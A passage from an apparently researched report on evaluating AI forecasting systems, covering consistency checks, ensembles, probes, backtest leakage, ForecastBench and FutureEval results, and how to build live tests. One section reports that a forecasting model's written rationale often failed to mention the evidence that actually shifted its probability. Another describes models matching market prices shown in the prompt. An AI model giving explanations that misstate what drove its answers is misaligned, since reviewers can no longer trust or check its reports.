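
The conditional check predicted accuracy best, perhaps because it requires three separate estimates to be consistent with each other. The negation check was no use for this on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

Part of the link between check results and forecast accuracy arises because more capable models do better at most tasks. The models' error rates on a general multiple-choice exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the correlations for the ten checks combined. The conditional check correlated more strongly with Brier scores than the exam did on both sets. However, the study covered only a small number of forecasters, all built on models from 2024, and picking out the best of ten checks usually overstates how well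 that check works.

These correlations compare one forecaster with another. They suggest that a company choosing between two vendors could get some early evidence of which is more accurate by counting contradictions. They don't show whether a vendor's contradictory forecasts are less accurate than its consistent ones, which someone deciding about a single contract would want to know. Contradictions may also be too common to be useful for flagging unreliable forecasts. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the platform questions.

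A forecaster can also be consistent and wrong. One that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. A forecaster that puts the chance of a strike at 5% and the chance of no strike at 95% passes the negation check even if the union has already voted to walk out.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair contradictions by adjusting the forecasts of a small model, GPT-4o-mini. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. In the strike example, making 50% and 60% consistent gives about 45% and 55%. If the true chance of a strike is 70%, this adjustment moves the forecast further from the truth.

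A failed check is therefore most useful as a reason to look at the evidence, because smoothing the numbers removes the warning without fixing its cause. At $8 a forecast, the conditional check adds $16 because it requires two extra questions.

### Disagreement between runs

Software that answers the same question several times often gives different probabilities, because each run searches and reasons a little differently. Averaging the probabilities ignores why they differ. The AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, uses another language model, called a supervisor, to investigate the differences.

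In the system Alur and colleagues describe, a supervisor reads the reasoning from ten runs and identifies what they disagree about, such as how often talks at a port have ended in a strike. It searches for the answer, makes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only when the rating is high, and otherwise keeps the average.

| Way of combining ten runs | Brier score |
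|---|---|
| A language model picks the best run | 0.1191 |
| A language model combines them without searching | 0.1168 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor with search | 0.1125 |

Without search, the language models did worse than simple arithmetic. Alur and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models gave too much weight to outliers. Search and the rule about high confidence appear to have fixed this, but the supervisor's lead over the simple average is only 0.0015. Even if the paired differences varied as little as they did in Tiwari and colleagues' test, confirming a lead that small would take about 5,000 independent questions. In Murphy's preliminary tests on similar questions, the method did worse than a simple average, though he gives no figures.

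One question put to Murphy's own forecaster was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. Five runs averaged 57%, but one gave only 28% because its reasoning took into account that the site used fixed map images, which somebody would have to edit by hand. The other four runs left this out, and the site did not make the change in time. A supervisor who asked why one forecast was so low would have found the most important fact. But this is one case chosen with the outcome known, and a single run that disagrees with the rest will often be wrong.

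Disagreement between runs could also serve as a flag, if the forecasts on which they differ are worse than they need to be. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested a version of this idea on 928 forecasts of how far the prices of shares and other assets would move in about three months. Seven AI "advisors" forecast each price move, all using Google's Gemini models but with different instructions about how to analyse an investment. Ramdowar sorted the forecasts by how much the advisors disagreed and compared the advisors' average forecast with a benchmark that always predicted no change. The errors are in percentage points.

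| Disagreement | Error of the advisors' average | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

The advisors' error doubled from the quarter of assets they agreed on most to the quarter they agreed on least, but so did the error of the benchmark, which ignores the advisors. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that agreement is a sign of reliability. The advisors tended to agree about steady assets, which are easier for any method to forecast. Selecting the quarter of assets with the steadiest past prices gave an error of 7.97, even lower than selecting by agreement, though this advantage almost disappeared when Ramdowar left out one of his four batches.

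The test had little chance of finding skill, because the advisors usually predicted small changes. Half of their average forecasts were within about three points of zero, so the errors of those forecasts could differ by at most about three points from the errors of the benchmark, which predicted no change. Ramdowar works for the company that runs the advisors, but the result does not favour the company. Across all the forecasts, the advisors' average error was 15.15 points, compared with 14.99 for the benchmark.

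A planner can still use disagreement to decide how wide a range of outcomes to prepare for. Before treating disagreement as evidence that a forecast is good or bad, a company should check that it predicts the forecast's advantage over a benchmark.

### Agreement between different models

A forecast from another company's model seems to be a more independent check than a second run of the same model. Scott Alexander used this kind of check when he compared FutureSearch's forecast about colds with Preseen's. Agreement between two systems is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

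Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 settled questions from Metaculus. Their errors, measured as probability minus outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. By the formula that Fortuna and Bertalanič credit to Kish, three forecasts with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The models also all overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7–14 percentage points on average.

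The correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models share mistakes, because the outcome is part of every error. If two perfect forecasters give 70% to an event that doesn't happen, both record an error of 0.7, although neither made a mistake. Spiro's models were also fairly old and did not use search.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives cleaner evidence by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Agreement on correct answers therefore doesn't raise the figure. Models chose the same wrong answer more often when they came from the same developer or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also did so more often, so a company that buys the two best models may get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

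Spiro suggests that the models make similar errors because they learn from much the same internet text and developers train them on human ratings in similar ways. If a widely copied article gives the wrong expiry date for the dockworkers' contract, several models may forecast the strike for the wrong month. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, cites research in which agreement between models on medical questions was only a weak sign that they were right.

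The value of a different opinion follows from an identity for the squared error of an average forecast:

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

If all the members agree, the last term is zero, and the average is no better than any of them. In the WorldAtlas example, the five runs had an average squared error of about 0.36, and the squared error of their average forecast was 0.32. Disagreement helped a little, but four of the five runs had missed the same fact.

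*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models, using 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best team took two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts were less similar to the other models'. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since other models could largely replace them. The researchers chose the team on the same questions they used to score it and gave no margins of error, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

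A second opinion is therefore more useful from a forecaster whose past errors differed from those of the first, even if that forecaster is slightly less accurate. Alexander probably learned more from the human superforecaster than from the second machine.

### Internal signals

A language model can also state how confident it is in a forecast, but Dai and colleagues found that forecasts with higher stated confidence did not generally have smaller errors. The spread between repeated answers was more informative, although it was less useful for distinguishing between forecasts that were all fairly uncertain.

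Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured language models' confidence from their activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to estimate from these activations the chance that a model's answer would be correct. They used questions with known answers for the training and left the models themselves unchanged.

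The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a fairly small model trained for forecasting. It answered questions such as where a court hearing would take place, and gave a probability that each answer was right. Answers it rated at about 93% were right only 70% of the time, and those it rated at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

The next table compares stated confidence with the probes on this model and two others. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, with answers grouped by confidence. The area under the curve again measures discrimination, which in this case is how well each method separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

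| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Area under the curve, stated | Area under the curve, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were much better calibrated than the stated probabilities on all three models, but on the main model the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It improved only the calibration, and a company could try to do the same by applying Platt scaling to the stated probabilities. The table shows the stated probabilities without any such correction. In a separate test on maths problems, one model's stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe after recalibration, with an error of 0.125 against 0.143.

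Recalibration is worth trying before probes because it needs only the forecasts and their outcomes. A probe needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell forecasts or closed models rarely provide. However, the results for GLM-4.5-Air suggest that a probe can also improve the ranking, which Platt scaling cannot do. The improvement for GLM-4.7-Flash was no longer clear after the researchers excluded runs where the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

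A probe, like a recalibration formula, can lose accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the main model's probe had a calibration error of 0.140. This was more than three times its usual error, but still below the 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

Some internal numbers are poor measures of confidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) used the probabilities that small models assigned to the words of their own answers. Both these probabilities and the models' stated confidence were poorly calibrated when judged against the Metaculus crowd, and neither was clearly better. A probe has the advantage that its training includes the outcomes of earlier questions.

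### What the written reasons leave out

Most reviewers see only a number and a written explanation, not the software's activations, and they tend to assume the explanation describes how the software arrived at the number.

Sarfati and colleagues tested this assumption by removing one news article at a time from the prompts of Eternis-Forecaster 8B and rerunning the forecasts. In 460 cases, the removal changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it usually did between runs with identical articles, so a reviewer would have read much the same explanation for a different probability.

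The 23% figure is rough. The researchers averaged only three runs for each set of articles, so some shifts may have been due to chance. They also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing its wording, which can miss a small but important edit.

False evidence that changed the forecast was much more likely to appear in the reasoning. When the researchers added a misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model changed its forecast and mentioned the article on 81% of them, and changed its forecast without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. Reviewers would therefore have a good chance of finding a fake article if they checked the cited sources, but would probably miss it if they checked only whether the argument made sense, because the model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence.

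In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the model answer without writing any reasoning first. It gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, with nearly the same confidence, and was only 1.9 percentage points less accurate. For most questions, then, the answer was largely fixed before the model wrote its explanation.

This may apply less to systems that search while they reason, since the Eternis model had all its articles from the start. In Murphy's WorldAtlas example, the sceptical run's forecast rose from 5% to 65% when it found the president's order, then fell to 28% in the last step, which combined its findings about the site's maps.

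The immediate answers could also help flag questions the model is likely to get wrong, using little computation. Sarfati and colleagues measured how widely the model's probability was spread over possible answers before reasoning, and divided the questions into three equal groups by this spread. With full reasoning, the model was right on 56% of questions in the group with the narrowest spread and 13% in the group with the widest. The articles for the widest-spread group rarely contained the correct answer, so more reasoning hardly helped. A company could send such questions back for more research before asking a person to review them.

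A reviewer who reads only the rationale can catch a false claim, an unsuitable source or an arithmetic mistake, but can't tell how much each reason contributed to the number. The reviewer can test this by removing an important source and running the forecast again. If the rationale for a 70% chance of a strike relies on a union ballot, the probability should fall when the reviewer removes the report of that ballot. If it stays at 70%, either other sources contain the same information or the ballot mattered less than the rationale implied.

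Removing a source and rerunning the forecast works without access to activations, provided the user can control which sources the software sees. Doing this for each of the 212 sources behind Alexander's forecast about colds would cost about $1,700 at $8 a run, and repeating the runs to average out noise would cost several times more. So a reviewer would have to pick the two or three sources the argument most depends on.

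Reviewers can also test the software's knowledge of the past, where the answers are already available. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that forecasting errors were associated with confident but false recall of nearby historical facts. This false recall harmed forecasts more than gaps in a model's knowledge did. Before relying on a forecast of a port strike, a reviewer could ask the model when the dockworkers last went on strike and for how long. A confident wrong answer would be a good reason to check the other facts in the forecast's explanation, though it wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, especially if the software had since looked up the correct dates.

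## Benchmarks and live contests scored against outcomes

Checking a forecast before the event can reveal a contradiction or a missing fact, but only outcomes show how accurate a forecaster has been. A backtest on past events can supply hundreds of outcomes in an afternoon, while a live test takes weeks or months. Many early claims that language models forecast as well as people therefore relied on backtests.

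### Why backtests mislead

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that information about the outcome can leak into the test, and that a good score on test questions may not carry over to the questions people need answered.

Leakage through training text is the easiest kind to prevent, because developers usually state when a model's training data ends, and testers can stick to later events. Leakage through search is harder to prevent. A tester can limit a search to pages dated before 1 March, but a website may have updated a February page in April without changing its date. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed a builder of forecasting software who found a case like this in his logs. The model never explicitly used the leaked information, but the builder thought it had tainted the forecast.

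The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If someone builds a backtest in 2026 from settled questions of the form "Will this happen by 2040?", nearly all of them will have settled as "yes", because most such questions can't settle as "no" before 2040. A model that always answers "yes" will therefore score very well.

A small amount of leakage can change a close result. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 in a backtest on two past rounds of ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, while the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111 (lower is better). If a leaked article moves a model's forecast from 50% to a correct 100%, its score on that question falls by 0.25. One such leak in every 80 questions would account for the whole difference.

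Alur and colleagues also tested the system live, on 64 questions. Outcomes cannot leak into a live test, but this one was small. If the standard deviation is 0.15, as assumed earlier, a test of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.05 or more, roughly 17 times the gap in the backtest.

In an older test on 177 past Metaculus questions, an LLM forecaster scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). Danny Halawi, who had built a similar forecaster, found that the result did not hold up on a different set of questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that wrongly dated search results may have leaked outcomes, and that the system beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, which nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts. Without the scaling, the system scored 0.0999.

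Even a test with no leakage can use questions unlike the ones an organisation needs answered. Public questions mostly concern events that many people follow and anyone can check. A manufacturer may want to know whether a supplier will deliver a mould by June, and the answer depends on information in emails that no search engine can find. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. One of his examples is the conditional forecast, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

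### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses only questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, as Epoch AI notes. Half of each round's 500 questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a chance of about 36%.

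In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events. In preliminary results for dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

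The superforecasters had last taken part two years earlier, when 39 of them made forecasts on a single date in July 2024. They and the current systems therefore answered different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the squared error of the forecast.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated these scores from the institute's published data and code. The author uses a pseudonym but links to the analysis code. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have settled, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score was therefore −0.0173, where a negative number means beating the market, and Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220.

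Comparing the two numbers assumes that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as it is now. The institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and that the ranking may shift as more questions settle. It also says the margins of error overlap enough that the results fit parity better than superiority. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but had apparently published no results from it by early December.

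Published scores can also change when the forecasts behind them haven't. The leaderboard converts adjusted scores to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In April 2026 the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen 4.7 points to 75.6, on forecasts made two years earlier, and Cassi scored 76.6. Dominus explains that the index depends on the markets' average error, which had grown as harder questions entered the pool. Anyone comparing two forecasters on this index should therefore use scores from the same day.

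### FutureEval

Metaculus runs a contest, now called FutureEval, in which professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season, so comparing them requires no adjustment for difficulty. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of these, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

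Metaculus then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. It picked the bots by their results on the questions the professionals had not answered, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(b ÷ h)

where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and h is the probability the humans gave to it. If the dockworkers strike after the bots said 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score −15.

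The earlier results in the next table come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the latest come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The interval for summer 2026 is an approximation based on Wilson's p-value.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
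| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The professionals' lead over the bots almost vanished between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots, though less so than before. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding weaker bots to the bot team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

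In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) retracts his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. When he wrote in August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and software. He works with Preseen, which makes one of the leading bots, but anyone can check the leaderboard.

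### "Not significantly different" and "equal"

A p-value is the chance of getting a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two teams were equally good. Metaculus calculated a p-value of 0.00001 for the professionals' 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025, so luck was not a plausible explanation. The p-value for their 0.26-point lead in summer 2026 was 0.935, which does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good.

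The interval for the summer results includes both a professional lead of more than six points and a bot lead of six. Summer had the smallest gap so far, but its estimate is less precise than spring's, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat even the spring result as a tie.

A vendor that tests its software on only 20 questions will seldom find it significantly worse than superforecasters, even if it is mediocre, because such a small test can easily miss a real difference. To show that two forecasters are interchangeable in practice, an organisation should decide before the test how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. If the limit were five points either way, the bots would have narrowly passed in spring and failed in summer.

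The same caution applies to ForecastBench, where the p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None is significant, but the xAI and Google DeepMind results support parity less well than Cassi's.

Many buyers don't need parity with human forecasters, and may accept slightly lower accuracy from an $8 forecast than from one that takes a team of people several weeks. FutureEval's intervals for 2026 are useful to these buyers because they exclude a deficit anywhere near the 20 points of 2025.

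### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and stands to lose customers if they believe that software forecasts just as well. *Not So Fast*, the company's reply to the July announcement, objects to the human baseline, the choice of questions and the use of market prices.

ForecastBench's baseline comes from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells forecasts from teams that discuss and revise them, and it cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. This is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but FutureEval avoids part of it by collecting new forecasts from professionals each season and combining them. In July, Good Judgment still said FutureEval's professionals won every contest "by a large margin", which does not fit the spring and summer results.

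Good Judgment objects to the choice of questions. It points out that the institute's own examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone with a sports database or climate records can make a good start on those, but Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there is little data. This objection matters more to most buyers than the age of the baseline, because a new round with superforecasters will not address it unless the questions change too.

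Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters expected AI to pass the benchmark by 2028, earlier than other groups did, but that some based this partly on the benchmark's design. One pointed out that if enough AI systems entered, one of them would eventually beat the human score by chance. Scoring the current leading system only on later questions would correct for this.

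Good Judgment's counter-evidence is thin. The company cites a backtest in which the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064. The Federal Reserve decides on rates about eight times a year, so there were at most about 14 decisions to compare.

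### Matching a price that everyone can see

The objection about market prices is the most serious. On ForecastBench, the prompt for each market question includes the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, a figure that a model could get by copying those prices.

Dominus calculated that an entrant who submitted the displayed price unchanged would score 70.93 on the index. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, beat that score by 4.67 points, and Cassi beat it by 5.67.

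Dominus also found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is harsher than the article suggests because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the price in the prompt (a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843). Only entrants with search tools could have found the newer price.

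Without that correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market significantly. Dominus considers leaving it out fair because others had singled them out beforehand. The argument is weak for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for ranking so high on much the same data.

The institute also runs its own, more basic models with and without the price. Their median score without it was 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With it, their median score was 68.1, which is lower than they would have scored by repeating the price.

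If a prediction market puts the chance of a port strike at 36% and an LLM forecaster gives 37%, a manager who can already see the market learns almost nothing for her $8. The software is useful to her if its forecast differs from the market price and tends to be right when it does, or if there is no market. Hardly any of a company's internal questions have a market, so a company should judge software by tests in which the software cannot look up a crowd's forecast. FutureEval comes closer to this than ForecastBench, although some builders told Dhawka and colleagues that their bots started from prediction-market prices for similar questions.

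### Ranges for quantities

Most questions in these tests have yes-or-no answers, but many business decisions depend on an amount. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 news articles. The background articles dated from January to August 2025, and the answers came from later news. This was a backtest, but the fixed article collection and the models' training cutoffs, all before September 2025, made leakage much less likely.

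None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. A warehouse that planned its space around Gemini's ranges would see outcomes fall outside them about twice as often as it expected. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same developer, so current models may be closer to 90%.

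Coverage was worst for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% when a model did one round of searching to 65% when it did five. The extra searching probably didn't cause this drop, because models search more when a question is hard. A company could use the number of searches to flag forecasts for review.

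Some of the misses may be failures to look up a fact rather than errors in forecasting. For example, one sample question asks how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide by 2035, a figure that governments settled in November 2024.

Wide ranges alone do not fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges that still contained only 68% of the answers, while GPT-5.1's ranges contained slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4's but scored better once width was also counted. A company with enough settled forecasts can correct the ranges itself by working out how much wider past ranges should have been to contain 90% of outcomes, then widening new ones by the same proportion. It should do this separately for small and large quantities, because coverage depends so much on the size of the quantity.

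### What prizewinning builders could not tell

Dhawka and colleagues, one of whom works for Metaculus, interviewed 15 people whose bots had won prizes in recent forecasting tournaments. The builders often could not tell why their bots had done well, or whether their latest change had helped.

Only two builders described backtesting. One ran a cheaper version of his bot on 30 to 100 past questions, at about $1 each, and still found the results very noisy. Another builder put his cost at €3 a question. A successful bot might earn a few thousand dollars in a season, so running a $100 test after every change could soon cost as much as the bot earns.

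The other developers improvised their tests. One used 17 questions of different types. Another asked for trivia, such as the name of a country's president, which can show that the program runs but not that it forecasts well. A third repeatedly asked whether humanity would be extinct by 2100. News rarely changes the answer much, so the question is a reasonable check for sudden malfunctions, but it will resolve too late for its score to help improve the bot.

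Bot builders did most of their checking by reading. One two-person team spent perhaps half its development time on logs, and another builder's bot produced ten megabytes of them for each forecast. Once a bot was running, its builder usually looked only at forecasts that seemed strange, such as those far from the crowd's. This kind of review misses forecasts that are wrong but look ordinary.

Some faults were invisible in the output. In one bot, a programming error occasionally replaced part of the prompt with the wrong text. The language model still produced a forecast that looked normal but was probably much worse. Another bot gave a near-certain probability that Google's share price would rise above a given level, because the price had been above that level before. Metaculus' *FutureEval* mentions a builder who lost about $500 in prize money to a bug that affected only a rare type of question.

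Builders also struggled to judge their own ideas. One bot combined 54 predictions for each question, and another weighted eight predictions by their adjusted confidence scores. Both were among the less competitive bots, while a third bot did respectably with one model and no averaging. Several builders concluded that added complexity rarely improves forecasts.

They may be right, but their tests were too small to show it. If two versions of a bot differed as little from question to question as the forecasts in Tiwari and colleagues' test did, fifty questions would reliably detect only a difference of 0.015 or more in Brier score. That is ten times what Bridgewater's supervisor gained over a simple average, so a test of this size could easily miss a worthwhile improvement. The interviews also covered only prizewinners, so we can't tell from them whether the losing bots were any simpler.

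### Building a live test

An organisation has more reason than a hobbyist to pay for a proper test, and it knows which questions matter to it. The main obstacles have been writing hundreds of questions with clear answers and finding out what happened.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how FutureSearch automated both the writing and settling of forecasting questions. FutureSearch started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles but also 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large companies. Language models with web search used these to draft 14,073 questions with exact rules for settling them. Other models rejected any question that was ambiguous, too easy or hard to settle automatically, and a program removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions. A manufacturer could start from its supplier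 contracts, project plans and board papers instead.

Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro look up the answer to each question in January 2026, after the events. Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which the copies disagreed. To measure the error rate, an expert resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The software had given the opposite answer on two and had failed to cancel two others that had no valid answer. The researchers estimate the error rate at about 5%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of the questions needed cancelling, compared with a historical rate of 8% for human-written questions on Metaculus.

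A question that isn't cancelled can still be a poor one. When outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions, they accepted about three-quarters, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and considered 8% too flawed to settle properly. Before the test begins, someone at the company who will use the forecasts should read at least a sample of the questions.

The scores suggest that the questions measure skill. About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 29% would score about 0.21, where lower is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134. However, Gemini 3 Pro also settled most of the questions. If it misread a question the same way when forecasting and when settling it, the mistake would count as a success. Settling questions with a model from a different developer is safer.

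Errors in settling questions also hide differences between forecasters, because they worsen a confident forecaster's score most. Suppose one forecaster gives 95% to everything that happens and another gives 80%. Their true Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.04. If the software records the wrong outcome for two questions in every 100, the scores become about 0.021 and 0.052, and the gap shrinks by a sixth. Checking an outcome by hand took 13 minutes on average, or about 325 hours for all 1,499. Checking the 131 disputed questions and a random 100 of the others would take about 50 hours and would probably catch many of the errors.

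Questions that settle within weeks produce a track record soonest. Some builders tested their bots in small two-week contests for this reason, but one complained that the questions needed little reasoning or depended too much on chance. Accuracy two weeks ahead is also weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead. An organisation can write questions with several horizons at the start, use the short ones to reject poor software quickly, and use the longer ones to check whether the remaining software keeps its advantage.

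Scoring forecasts against outcomes depends on records that nobody can change after the outcome. For each forecast, the organisation should save the probability, the time, the exact question and the rule for settling it, the software version, and the sources the software retrieved. Somebody outside the forecasting team should hold these records. They should also include people's forecasts and any benchmark forecasts, which should be hidden from the software until it has answered.

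Saved sources also let an organisation test a model upgrade without waiting for new outcomes, as long as the new model's training data ends before the events it is asked to forecast. Bosse and colleagues collected their web research in October 2025 and kept it separate from the forecasting step. When Gemini 3 Pro came out later, they gave it the stored research, told it that the date was still October, and scored it on the same questions.

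The rules must also cover missing forecasts. In spring 2026, FutureSearch's own bot had an average score that would have put it in the top five at FutureEval, but it finished 41st because it had answered only 51 questions and Metaculus ranks bots by total score. On ForecastBench, a missing forecast counts as a forecast of 50%. Without a rule of this kind, software that crashes on difficult questions would score better than software that attempts them.
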